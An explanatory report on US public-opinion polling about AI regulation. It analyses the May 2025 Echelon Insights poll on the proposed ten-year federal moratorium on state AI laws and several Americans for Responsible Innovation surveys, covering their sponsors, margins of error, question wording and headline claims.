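# Americans for Responsible Innovation, Echelon Insights and US polling on AI safety regulation

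## Who commissioned the polls and what Congress was deciding

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their laws on artificial intelligence (AI) for ten years. In the days around the vote, the polling firm Echelon Insights asked 1,022 registered voters about the proposal, and 59% opposed it. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media and technology, commissioned the poll. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group that lobbies for AI rules, was an ally in the campaign against the provision in Congress but did not sponsor the poll.

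Common Sense Media commissioned the Echelon Insights poll. In the group's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), its chief executive, James Steyer, calls it "our new poll". Mashable's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act contains a very unpopular AI provision* (2025) describes Echelon as working "on behalf of Common Sense Media". The consumer group Public Citizen, which also opposed the ban, credits both organisations in its long list of AI surveys, *Years of Polling Show Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*. Web searches turned up no survey that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) commissioned from Echelon Insights in 2024 or 2025. ARI has used another firm, Morning Consult, for surveys including the one in its *New Poll* (2026).

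A poll's sponsor is the organisation that commissions and pays for it, not the firm that conducts it. A topline is the published list of a poll's questions with the overall percentage for each answer. Registered voters are people enrolled to vote, a narrower group than all adults and a wider one than likely voters, whom pollsters expect to turn out. Public Citizen mixes up the last two terms, calling the people in the Echelon poll "likely voters" in one entry and "registered voters" in another. The margin of error is how far chance in sampling alone would usually move a result.

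The Echelon poll's margin of error was 3.4 percentage points, according to Mahoning Matters' *Trump budget bill would ban AI regulation*, so allowing only for chance, the true figure for opposition could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 62%. A rough rule for the margin in a simple random sample of n people is 1/√n, which gives 3.1 points for 1,022 people. Pollsters often publish a slightly wider margin because they weight some respondents more heavily than others. Margins also grow quickly for subgroups. In a national poll of May 2026, Marquette University (2026) put the margin at 3.4 points for all 1,001 adults and 5.3 points for the 413 Republicans among them. These margins don't cover errors that come from the questions themselves. Fox News (2026) warns in its own topline that "question wording and order can influence results".

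### The three organisations

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023 and launched it publicly in March 2024. In ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, they say they aim to help policymakers build a framework that protects the public while fostering innovation. The group works on current harms, national security and emerging risks, and describes itself as bipartisan. It is a 501(c)(4) social-welfare organisation, so it can lobby without a fixed limit, but its donors get no charitable deduction. It takes no money from for-profit corporations or non-US entities.

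ARI names several backers, including Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and its two founders. Its largest publicly traceable gift came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records a recommended grant of $3 million over two years, under its programme on risks from advanced AI. Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, which draws on tax filings, lists $2,948,728 to ARI in fiscal year 2025. The amounts are so close that they probably describe the same grant, so adding them could count it twice.

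ARI's 2024 tax return, reproduced on the nonprofit-data site Siviq, reports revenue of $5.2 million and spending of $2.6 million. At the end of the year, donors had pledged but not yet paid $3.1 million. ARI spent $1.36 million on advocacy and lobbying, about two thirds of its programme spending, including $467,500 in fees to outside lobbyists. The return lists only contractors who earned more than $100,000, which were two lobbying firms and the law firm DLA Piper. A single poll can cost less than that, so the list doesn't show whether ARI paid a pollster. ARI also owed $110,283 to the Center for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that does AI policy research and education. That group has its own $3 million recommendation from the same funder, in Open Philanthropy's *Center for Responsible Innovation General Support*.

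Based on these records, ARI appears to depend on philanthropy, much of it from a funder worried about advanced AI, and to spend most of its money trying to change policy. It has a policy stake in the results of its polls but no evident commercial stake.

Later in 2025, Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, formed Public First Action, a separate 501(c)(4) that supports AI transparency rules and chip export controls and opposes federal efforts to override state AI laws. Carson's role in running the group matters more for ARI's 2026 polls than for the events of May 2025. Unlike ARI, Public First Action accepts corporate money. The AI company Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, on terms that the company later said ruled out election advertising. By October the group had spent more than $23 million in that year's primary elections. ARI also has a small political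 action committee, which files reports with the FEC (2026), the federal campaign-finance regulator.

Common Sense Media is much better known to the public. Steyer founded it, and by its own count its ratings, research and teaching materials reach more than 150 million users worldwide and 1.4 million educators a year. It also campaigns for laws on children's privacy and online safety. Its release on the Echelon poll names no donors. On 21 May 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) and three youth and child-advocacy groups led 77 organisations in asking congressional leaders to reject the ban. Echelon interviewed voters from 20 to 22 May, so Common Sense Media had publicly opposed the ban before it could have seen the full results. It published them a week later as an argument for removing the provision.

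Kristen Soltis Anderson and Patrick Ruffini, who both came out of Republican politics, founded Echelon Insights. A pollster whom Republicans recognise is useful to a sponsor trying to persuade a Republican Senate. Anderson said in the sponsor's release that voters "don't want the federal government to tell states" how to handle AI's dangers to children. Two months earlier, the firm had worked with Lake Research Partners on the survey in Common Sense Media's *Parents and Kids Agree* (2025), and the two firms worked with Common Sense Media (2026) again the following March on research about families and AI. The founders' Republican background makes it less likely that the firm tilted the sample or the questions to please Democrats, but it doesn't make questions that favour the client any less likely.

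### Preemption and the moratorium

Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress can use this power, called preemption, to override state laws on a subject or bar states from making any. It often does so by setting a national standard that replaces the various state ones, but it can also remove state rules without replacing them.

The 2025 proposal, widely called the moratorium, would have lasted ten years from enactment. During that time, no state or local government could have enforced any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Mahoning Matters prints the clause in full. States could still have passed AI laws and kept existing ones, but officials could not have enforced them. News reports and poll questions tended to shorten this to a ban on states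 regulating AI, which describes the effect fairly but is less precise than the text.

The case for preemption is that companies selling across the country would otherwise face many different and sometimes inconsistent rules. Even some critics of the moratorium accept this. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls preemption "a worthwhile goal" in *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, because fragmented state law does burden innovation. It objects to a moratorium that comes with only a promise of federal legislation later. Steyer argued similarly in the release on the Echelon poll that the ban would stop states from acting "without putting any federal protections in place". A person could consistently oppose the moratorium and support a strong national AI law that overrode weaker state ones.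 A poll that asks only about the moratorium cannot distinguish that person from someone who wants states to keep their powers whatever Congress does.

### From the House to the Senate

Republican leaders put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Reconciliation bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, but Senate rules restrict them to matters that affect the budget. Steyer's first argument against the moratorium was that it had nothing to do with the budget. The House passed the bill on 22 May 2025.

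In the Senate, the provision's backers tied it to federal funding for broadband infrastructure. States would be free to regulate AI, but "on the pain of forfeiting access to federal funding", according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025). Late on 29 June, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz released another revision, which Common Sense Media (2025) opposed the next day as an attempt to roll back state protections for children.

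These changes limit what the May poll can show. Echelon finished interviewing on the day the House voted, before the Senate's version existed, so its respondents were judging a flat ten-year ban and could not consider a choice between AI laws and broadband money.

ARI spent June organising against the moratorium. According to Chris MacKenzie's *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, the group helped assemble a coalition of more than 130 advocacy groups and another of 260 state legislators, and helped gather over 25,000 voter petitions to Congress. On the Thursday before the vote, it also held a press conference at which Republican state lawmakers spoke against the moratorium. Allied groups ran a petition too, and Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* cites the Echelon findings in support of it. The two petition counts may overlap. Because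 people choose whether to sign petitions, the totals are evidence of organisation but a poor measure of how voters in general felt.

Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision. By then its opponents included state attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors, according to Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. Carson credited the public, saying the moratorium threatened so many laws important to voters that it mobilised policymakers and advocates across the country. That may be part of the explanation, but governors and attorneys general also had their own authority to defend, whatever the polls showed. The margin is also a poor measure of how senators felt about preemption, because a provision's supporters have little reason to go on record for it once it is certain to lose. Cruz, who had been negotiating a version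 of the moratorium two days earlier, voted to remove it.

Carson also left some room for compromise in a statement after the vote. "Freezing state AI laws without a serious replacement is a political nonstarter," Carson said, objecting to a freeze without a federal standard.

### After the Senate vote

Within months, President Donald Trump, Cruz and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led a new push to bar states from passing or enforcing AI laws. Republicans in Congress sought to add the ban to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as must-pass. In *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet*, the progressive group Demand Progress complains that Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, declined to take a position on the plan, saying it had not yet reached the leadership. The defence bill passed without the provision.

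Trump then signed an executive order on state AI laws in December 2025. A president cannot void a state statute by order, so the administration directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and federal agencies to pressure states through funding conditions. CSIS criticised the order partly on diplomatic grounds, arguing that the United States cannot credibly ask other countries for a unified approach to AI rules when it has no legislation of its own.

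In 2026 the dispute spread into narrower bills. In March the House was advancing H.R. 7757, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, which its opponents saw as disguised preemption. National Parents Union's *NPU Poll* (2026) criticizes it as a bill that "guts stronger state protections" and gives the technology industry a legal shield. The union presented that criticism alongside a new survey of 1,511 public-school parents. The pollster it hired was again Echelon Insights.

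By May the White House was considering a different kind of executive order that would strengthen federal oversight of AI models. ARI backed the idea and released a supporting survey of Republican voters in a statement by Giovanni Rocco, *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*. More federal oversight would not by itself displace state law, though it could provide the national standard that the 2025 moratorium lacked. As of late 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed any general law overriding state AI laws.

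## What the May 2025 Echelon Insights poll asked and found

When the Echelon poll asked voters directly about the moratorium, 59% somewhat or strongly opposed it. Mahoning Matters puts support at 25%, which leaves about 16% who took neither side. Accounts of the poll also quote a figure of 81%, but the 59% is a clearer measure of opposition because the 81% is the share who agreed with an argument against the moratorium, including some who supported the moratorium.

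### How Echelon ran the poll

Neither Common Sense Media's release nor the Mahoning Matters report includes the full questionnaire or explains how Echelon reached people for the interviews of 20 to 22 May, weighted their answers or ordered the questions. The release refers readers elsewhere for more information, so some of these details may be public. For comparison, Fox News lists 109 landline interviews, 635 cellphone interviews and 258 online responses for one of its AI polls. The *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025) from TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, gives the question number for each finding.

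Echelon Insights' *May 2025 Voter Omnibus* (2025), its regular national survey from earlier that month, gives an idea of the firm's usual practice. Echelon questioned 1,000 voters online, whom it found through Lucid, an exchange that supplies survey respondents, and matched to a file of voter records. This is a non-probability sample, meaning Echelon did not pick voters at random from the whole electorate. The firm tries to correct for this by weighting on gender, age, race, education, region, party and voting history. It also includes trap questions to catch people who aren't paying attention.

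Weighting changed the party balance in the omnibus results. In the raw sample, 354 people called themselves Republicans and 400 called themselves Democrats. After weighting, Republicans were 39% of the total and Democrats 38%.

Echelon surveyed only registered voters in the omnibus, then weighted their answers to resemble those of likely voters. It may have used the same method for Common Sense Media, which might explain why Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) uses both "registered" and "likely" for the same sample.

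The missing detail about how people were interviewed matters because they may answer a live interviewer differently than they would answer on a screen, especially about a subject like sexual content and children. Party weighting probably matters less for the main result. Republicans opposed the moratorium less than other voters did, so a sample with too few Republicans would overstate opposition. But if Republicans also made up 39% of this sample, about 65% of everyone else must have opposed the moratorium for the total to reach 59%. Getting the Republican share wrong by ten points would then change the total by only about 1.5 points.

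### The question about the moratorium

According to Common Sense Media's release, voters gave their view on "including a provision into the budget bill that would preempt states" from regulating AI for ten years. That may be a paraphrase of the question. If it is close to the actual wording, the question is fairly neutral, because it describes the proposal without giving a reason to like or dislike it.

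The question combines several things a voter could object to. Some people might have accepted a two-year pause but not a ten-year one. Others might have disliked putting AI policy in a budget bill, whatever they thought of state AI laws. Asking about these together was reasonable because Congress was considering exactly that combination, but the result doesn't show what voters thought of each part. Public Citizen lists the result under a heading that voters "Overwhelmingly Reject Federal Preemption of State AI Regulation", which is broader than what Echelon asked.

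Many respondents had probably never heard of the provision. The Institute for Family Studies wrote that Americans were unaware of it when the House passed the bill, on the last day of Echelon's interviews. If so, the 59% is mostly a first reaction to a one-sentence description. Such reactions are informative, but they can change easily when people hear opposing arguments.

Among Republicans, 50% opposed the moratorium, 31% supported it, and about 19% did neither. Common Sense Media headlined its release "Strong Bipartisan Opposition". Republicans leaned against the moratorium, but the poll doesn't show that a majority opposed it. The word "strong" is hard to check because neither account separates voters who strongly opposed the moratorium from those who somewhat opposed it.

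### How much chance could change these numbers

For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error for one percentage is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people. The margin is widest when p is 0.5, where it is 3.1 points, the same as under the rough rule. Echelon states a margin of 3.4 points, which matches a simple random sample of about 830 people. Weighting probably explains the difference, as in the omnibus, where Echelon gives 3.8 points for 1,000 people.

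Echelon says it calculated the omnibus's margin of error "the way it would be for a random sample". This convention treats the weighted volunteers in an online panel as if they had been drawn at random, so the margin doesn't account for the possibility that people who join survey panels may think differently about AI from people who don't.

The lead of one answer over another has a wider margin than either answer alone. If one person switches from opposing to supporting, opposition falls and support rises, so the lead changes twice. The formula for two answers to the same question is:

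1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n)

Opposition led by 34 points among all voters, with a margin of error of about 5.2 points, so chance alone could not plausibly explain the lead.

The Republican result is less precise because it comes from fewer people. The release doesn't include their number, but 400 is a reasonable assumption because the omnibus had 354 Republicans, or 426 counting independents who leaned Republican. With p₁ = 0.50, p₂ = 0.31 and n = 400, the margin of error on the 19-point lead is about 8.6 points. Widening it for weighting, in the same proportion as Echelon's overall margin, gives about 9.6 points, so the true lead could plausibly be from 9 to 29 points. The assumed 400 doesn't need to be exact, because even with the allowance for weighting, the lead would be within the margin of error only if the poll had included about 100 Republicans or fewer.

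Given the sampling error, the direction of Republican opinion is fairly clear, but its strength is quite uncertain. The 50% figure alone has a margin of error of about five points, so the true share of Republicans opposed could have been a little above or below half.

### Why 81% is not the level of opposition

The 81% comes from a message test, which measures agreement with an argument rather than support for a policy. Echelon gave voters a statement that began "Advances in AI are exciting but also bring risks" and went on to say that, with the technology changing so quickly, states should not have to "sit on the sidelines" for ten years. Mahoning Matters reports that 81% agreed and 11% disagreed.

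A voter can agree with this statement for several reasons. Almost anyone could accept the first part, including people who run AI companies. The second part describes the moratorium in terms its supporters wouldn't choose. The statement leaves out the arguments for a moratorium, such as the cost to companies of following different rules in different states. People also have some tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them.

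Some voters supported the moratorium even though they agreed with the statement, which was an argument against it. While 81% of voters agreed with the statement, only about 75% opposed the moratorium or took no side. At least 6% must therefore have both agreed with the statement and supported the moratorium, assuming that the whole sample answered both questions. That is about a quarter of the moratorium's supporters. Among Republicans, 78% agreed with the statement, and the overlap was at least 9% of Republicans, or nearly three in ten of those who supported the moratorium. The real overlap could be much larger in both cases.

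Echelon also tested a statement that "States should have the right to make laws about technology" and that Congress should not take that right away. 77% agreed and 13% disagreed. Another statement said that "Congress should not ban states from enacting or enforcing their own laws" on children's online safety and privacy, and 81% agreed while 12% disagreed. This 81% is separate from the earlier 81% and concerns a narrower subject. Someone could want states to keep their child-safety laws and still want Congress to block state rules on how companies test AI models, for example.

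In another question, 70% said that Congress should not prohibit state AI and technology regulation "because it could roll back protections for kids and teens". Because the question presented this reason as sound, a voter who thought the moratorium would leave child protections alone had no obvious way to say so. It's unclear why this item scored 11 points lower than the other statement about children. Echelon may have offered an opposing statement as an alternative here, which would make agreement less automatic.

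Common Sense Media gives Republican figures for four of the items:

| Item | All voters | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose the moratorium in the budget bill | 59% | 50% | 9 points |
| Congress should not prohibit state rules, because of risks to children | 70% | 68% | 2 points |
| States should not have to "sit on the sidelines" | 81% | 78% | 3 points |
| Concerned about children seeing sexualised AI content | 93% | 95% | −2 points |

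Republicans were noticeably less opposed to the moratorium than other voters when asked about it directly, but the gap nearly disappeared when a question gave them a reason to object. The reason about children raised the Republican figure by 18 points over the direct question and the overall figure by 11. These results suggest which arguments appeal to Republicans, which is useful to a campaign that needs Republican senators and a legitimate thing for a poll to find out. They don't show that 68% or 78% of Republicans opposed the moratorium, or that they would have after hearing the arguments in its favour. The two accounts include no statements that argue for the moratorium.

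The distinction gets lost as people repeat the numbers. Tech by Slopes' blog post *A Dangerous Disconnect* (2025) reports that 81% of registered voters opposed the moratorium, but the correct figure is 59%. Common Sense Media did not make that mistake, but its release makes it easier to make by giving the 81% before the 59%. Its *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* also opens its summary of the poll with the finding that more than four in five voters agreed with the "sidelines" statement.

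### Children, trust and the budget bill

Much of the questionnaire was about children. Respondents were concerned about sexualised content (93%) and the effect of social media on children and teenagers (90%). Public Citizen also reports concern about deepfakes (92%) and the effect of AI chatbots and companions on young people (85%). Most respondents (87%) said states should be able to enforce social media laws, including requirements for warning labels for children.

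Concern this widespread can't explain why people disagreed about the moratorium, because most of its supporters shared it. By the same arithmetic, at least 18 of the 25 percentage points of support for the moratorium came from voters worried about children seeing sexualised AI content. They may have expected Congress to deal with the problem, or they may not have connected it with the moratorium.

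The widest margin in the release, 86% to 7%, comes from a question that asked voters to choose between two approaches. The first focuses on protecting children and teenagers from dangers online, and the second "generally avoids regulation in pursuit of economic growth and innovation". The remaining 7% suggests that Echelon may have accepted "unsure" as an answer. The options are lopsided because protecting children has no stated drawback, while growth and innovation come only with avoiding regulation. Neither option mentions states, so a voter who wanted one strict federal law would naturally choose the first. The result is good evidence that voters reject a hands-off approach to children's safety online, but little evidence of which level of government they want to act.

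Two other questions address that more directly. The release reports that 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on state regulation but compatible with a federal law that overrides only some state rules. On trust, 53% had more faith in state and local leaders to "regulate AI appropriately", 15% had more faith in lawmakers in Washington, and about a third didn't choose either. Public Citizen reports the 53% and, separately, a margin of more than three to one in favour of the states. These are probably the same result, since 53 to 15 is about three and a half to one.

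Common Sense Media also reports that 52% of voters said the provision made them less likely to support the budget bill, while 15% said it made them more likely to. The 52% could include people who already disliked the bill, so it doesn't show that half of voters turned against it. In Echelon's omnibus that month, 44% of voters were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and most of them were unlikely to support a Republican budget bill. The release gives no party breakdown for this question, so a Republican senator could not tell how many of the 52% might otherwise have supported the bill.

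### Whether earlier questions affected later ones

The survey had so many questions about children that question order could have affected the results. If voters answered questions about sexualised content and chatbots before the moratorium question, they may have had those dangers in mind, which could have raised opposition. If the moratorium question came first, it could instead have influenced the later answers. The press release starts with the findings on children, but press releases follow the sponsor's priorities and need not match the order of the questionnaire. Neither Mahoning Matters nor Public Citizen mentions question order or criticises the questions in any other way.

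Without the question order, there is no basis for saying that the 59% is inflated. A topline in the style of Echelon's omnibus would show the order, because it numbers the items and marks where the firm shuffled them. To measure the size of any effect, Echelon would have had to ask a random half of the sample the moratorium question first and compare the halves. A separate survey by the Institute for Family Studies offers some reassurance. It asked voters in June whether they supported or opposed the moratorium, and 55% opposed it, which is much closer to Echelon's 59% than to its 81%.

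## What Americans for Responsible Innovation's own polls measured

ARI has published at least five surveys since 2024, all conducted by Morning Consult. They measure how worried Americans are about various uses of AI and, in some cases, which rules Americans would support. None of the published questions is about preemption or the moratorium, so the surveys neither support nor undercut the Echelon finding.

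In a 2025 statement for Common Sense Media's petition against the moratorium, Carson said voters "support the safeguards that state lawmakers are putting in place". ARI's poll that February had found concern about AI and a general wish for more regulation, but it included no published question about state laws. Evidence for Carson's claim would have to come from other polls, such as Echelon's.

| Interviews | Sample | Margin of error | Main subject |
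|---|---|---|---|
| 16–19 October 2024 | 2,001 registered voters | 2 points | Election misinformation |
| 13–15 February 2025 | 2,076 registered voters | 2 points | National security; chatbots |
| 6–8 March 2026 | 2,200 adults | 2 points | Surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| 8–10 May 2026 | 750 Republican voters | 4 points | Federal oversight of AI models |
| 17–19 July 2026 | 2,202 registered voters | 2 points | Data centres |

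The toplines for 2025 and 2026 mention demographic weighting but not how Morning Consult found its respondents. They round each answer's share to a whole percentage, so the sum of two shares can be off by a point.

### Misinformation, national security and chatbots

In the 2024 survey, 55% of voters said they had come across AI-generated fake information during the presidential election, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. ARI's headline, in MacKenzie's *Polling Shows Most Voters Say They've Been Exposed to AI Misinformation*, is accurate because it includes the word "say", since people can mistake real footage for a fake or miss a convincing fake. The release also says that 31 states had no law on AI in elections, but the 55% figure doesn't show whether voters wanted one.

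ARI published the February 2025 survey in two parts. For the part on security, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), Morning Consult told voters that foreign adversaries "could use artificial intelligence to harm the U.S." through cyberattacks, espionage and other means. When asked how likely this was, 76% answered very or somewhat likely. ARI used the figure in MacKenzie's *Poll: Voters Concerned About AI National Security Risks*. The figure doesn't measure support for a policy, because a voter could expect such attacks and still think that no AI law would prevent them.

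In the same topline, about 72% agreed that the United States should restrict chip sales to China and 10% disagreed. Morning Consult told respondents the purpose of the restriction, "to prevent them from developing advanced AI", but did not mention any possible cost, such as lost sales for American chipmakers.

ARI also announced that national security topped voters' priorities. Morning Consult had asked voters to tick every AI issue they wanted the Trump administration to address, and 63% ticked national security, 57% misinformation, 50% deepfakes and 46% job losses. These figures don't show which issue voters would rank first. In the topline, the question follows seven others on China, foreign threats and technological competition, so if Morning Consult asked them in that order, national security was already on voters' minds.

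The other part of the survey, ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) on chatbots, has some firmer evidence about rules. Among voters, 68% strongly agreed and 14% somewhat agreed that under-16s should be prohibited from using chatbots designed for romantic or erotic relationships. If a chatbot encourages someone to cause harm and the harm occurs, 87% would hold the company accountable. In one of ARI's more balanced questions, Morning Consult asked whether voters were more concerned that government would not go far enough in regulating chatbots or that it would go too far. 58% chose not far enough and 24% chose too far. "Government" could mean federal or state government, so the answer doesn't show what they think about preemption. MacKenzie's *Voters Alarmed by AI Chatbots' Impacts, Polling Finds* leaves out the 58% figure and leads with concern about young people.

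Morning Consult may have asked more questions in February than ARI published. The two parts ARI published contain five pages of questions in total, but the demographic tables in the chatbot file start on page 8. That could also be a result of how someone assembled the file.

### Surveillance and autonomous weapons

The March 2026 poll came during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. The Pentagon had barred Anthropic's model because the company would not let it be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Carson had joined former defence and intelligence officials in asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of the company. He was not a neutral observer, because Anthropic had funded Public First Action, the other group he helps run.

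One question described the dispute without naming Anthropic. 41% of adults thought the government should negotiate limits or safeguards if a company refuses to allow these uses, 16% thought it should ban the company from doing business in the country, and 12% thought it should require the company to allow them. The other 31% were not sure.

ARI's headline was "Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons". The weapons claim is roughly accurate. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for March, 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment", and almost as many supported requiring a human operator's approval.

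The part about surveillance is wrong. Limits on the government's use of AI surveillance tools had 57% support and 26% opposition. The figure near three-quarters comes from the 76% who said they were concerned after reading that "some experts warn" of unprecedented surveillance. ARI's headline presents this concern as support for limits, which was 19 points lower. Support was 66% on a question that combined safeguards on surveillance and on autonomous weapons.

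Even support for human control of weapons depends partly on whether the question is phrased for or against it. When Morning Consult asked whether AI weapons should "ever be allowed to decide on their own" to take a life, 57% disagreed and 29% agreed. Support for human control was thus 18 points lower than the 75%. Some people may generally support human control but accept rare exceptions, and others may tend to agree with whatever they read.

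ARI's release also attributes these concerns to "American voters", although the sample was of all adults and only 78% of them were voters.

### Republican voters and federal testing

Morning Consult interviewed only self-identified Republicans for the May 2026 poll, which left out independents who lean towards the party. The poll's topline, ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), has ten questions.

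The second question told respondents that President Trump "is considering a plan" to let the federal government test advanced AI systems for national security risks before their release. In response, 47% strongly supported the plan and 30% moderately supported it, which adds up to 77%, or 76% using the unrounded counts. Another 13% opposed the plan and 11% were not sure.

The fifth question offered three approaches and did not mention Trump. Of the respondents, 71% chose legally required independent security testing for the most advanced systems, 17% chose voluntary testing by companies, and 12% chose release without any testing standards. The question was a forced choice, with no "not sure" option.

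The two results concern different policies. The plan in the second question would let the government run tests, while the fifth question was about requiring independent tests and didn't specify who would run them. The difference between 77% and 71% therefore can't measure how much Trump's name added.

The 71% is the better evidence of support for mandatory testing, because respondents could choose a voluntary alternative. Morning Consult offered no alternative when it asked about compulsory third-party audits, and 85% were in favour. But the question behind the 71% did not mention cost, delay or competition with China. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026), a news report from the same month, reports that Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement split 42% to 42% between making AI safe and developing it as fast as possible to beat China.

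Another question shows how much the available answers can affect a result. Asked how the government should approach risky AI systems, half of respondents chose a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses for medicines, 41% chose a requirement for government approval before release, and 9% chose neither. The first two add up to 91% for compulsory review, but there was no voluntary option. On the fifth question, 216 of the 750 respondents had preferred voluntary testing or no testing standards. Only 69 chose "neither" here, so at least 147 of those 216, about two thirds, rejected mandatory testing on one question and picked compulsory review on the other. Many of these respondents probably did not hold firm views.

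Morning Consult also asked respondents to choose between quotations from two officials. Of the respondents, 12% agreed with David Sacks, identified as the former White House AI czar, who wanted to "let the private sector cook", and 71% agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who promised to "make sure that things stay safe". ARI presents this as scepticism about Sacks's approach. It may be, but Bessent's quotation proposes no policy and few people would object to it.

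The release's headline is "Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals". The federal testing result fits that headline best, but Rocco doesn't quote it. The 77% in the release comes from a question about whether Trump should negotiate an AI agreement with China. The question included the claim that Trump could "force them to agree to American rules" that would keep AI from terrorists and away from nuclear weapons. Republicans were therefore judging a successful negotiation by their own president, with no concessions to China.

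### What Trump's name may have added

Many voters have no settled opinion on how to test AI systems. A Republican who trusts Trump may take the president's interest in a plan as a sign that it is sensible, or that it isn't the kind of regulation Republicans usually oppose. Others may use the question to show support for him. Either response would raise support for the plan among Trump's voters without changing what they think of testing itself.

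The effect could go the other way in a broader sample. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in October 2026. Demand Progress (2025) used his name in that way when it asked how voters would react if their Democratic member of Congress supported a bill against state AI regulation and described the bill as "primarily being proposed by Donald Trump and some Republicans".

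ARI's May poll is some evidence that Republican support doesn't depend entirely on Trump. Between 71% and 85% of respondents supported some form of oversight in later questions that didn't name him. But they had already read two questions linking him to AI safeguards, and 89% had just agreed with his statement that there should be safeguards, so his influence could have carried over. Better evidence comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, a university survey in which a majority of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

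A split-sample test would measure the effect directly. Morning Consult would ask a random half of the respondents the question as ARI published it. The other half would read about "a plan that would allow the federal government to test advanced AI systems", with no mention of Trump or the White House and the rest of the wording unchanged. Because the split is random, any difference beyond sampling error would come from the missing words. The question would have to come before any other mention of Trump. A third version that mentioned only "White House officials" could separate the effect of Trump's name from that of official backing.

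The margin of error on the difference between the two halves is:

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the levels of support in each half, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents. With 375 people in each half and support of 77% and 71%, the margin is about 6 points, even before allowing for weighting. A poll of 750 could detect a large effect, such as a fall from 77% to 60%, but could easily miss a five-point change. Cutting the margin to about 3 points would take about 3,000 respondents.

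If support stayed near 77% without Trump's name, ARI could fairly claim that Republicans liked the plan on its merits. If it fell to 60%, most would still be in favour, but 17 points of support would depend on him. Both figures would be useful to a member of Congress, because the version with Trump's name is closer to how voters would hear about the plan while he supports it, and the version without it is a better guide to how much support would remain if he changed his mind.

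### Data centres

ARI's July release, "On Data Centers, Voters Prefer Guardrails and Transparency Over Moratoriums", is about a halt to building data centres, not the moratorium on state AI laws. Its headline matches the question asked in ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for July, in which 57% preferred clear rules that would allow responsible construction and 23% preferred to halt all new data centres.

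The rules option included transparency, community input, public benefits and protection from higher electricity bills, while the alternative was a complete halt with no stated benefit. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (2026) reports that when an earlier Morning Consult poll gave lower electricity demand as the reason to stop building, 45% wanted to stop and 38% to continue. The 57% of voters who chose the rules preferred these conditions to a total ban, but they may not welcome data centres.

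ARI's slides, *Data Center National Polling* (2026), also claim that 71% want stronger rules or limits on construction. That figure combines the 42% who saw benefits but wanted stronger rules with the 29% who thought the costs outweighed the benefits. Someone who wanted to promote data centres could instead add the 42% to the 14% who supported construction outright, and report that 56% of voters see benefits. Both sums are correct, but the separate figures are more informative.

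A lack of public input, higher electricity bills and hidden subsidies tied as Americans' biggest concern, at 77% each. Electricity bills had the largest share of very concerned respondents, at 53%. Carson, however, said that the biggest concern was "being shut out of the conversation". The survey asked about public input twice, once with the added phrase "sidelining voters who deserve a say". This loaded wording made little difference (concern was 77% with it and 75% without it), but the same people answered both versions and may have wanted to be consistent.

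### From a general rule to a particular bill

ARI came closest to testing a named proposal with the "Data Center Bill of Rights", which 73% supported in July. Morning Consult described it as a list of rights, including affordable electricity and a say in the process, without explaining who would enforce or pay for them. By contrast, AIPI (2026), another group that polls on AI policy, named the Chip Security Act, a bill then before Congress, in its question and described what exporters of advanced chips would have to do.

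Support for a principle often, but not always, shrinks once people learn a bill's drawbacks and hear from its opponents. In the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals under consideration in Congress. ARI's published questions include no comparable test.

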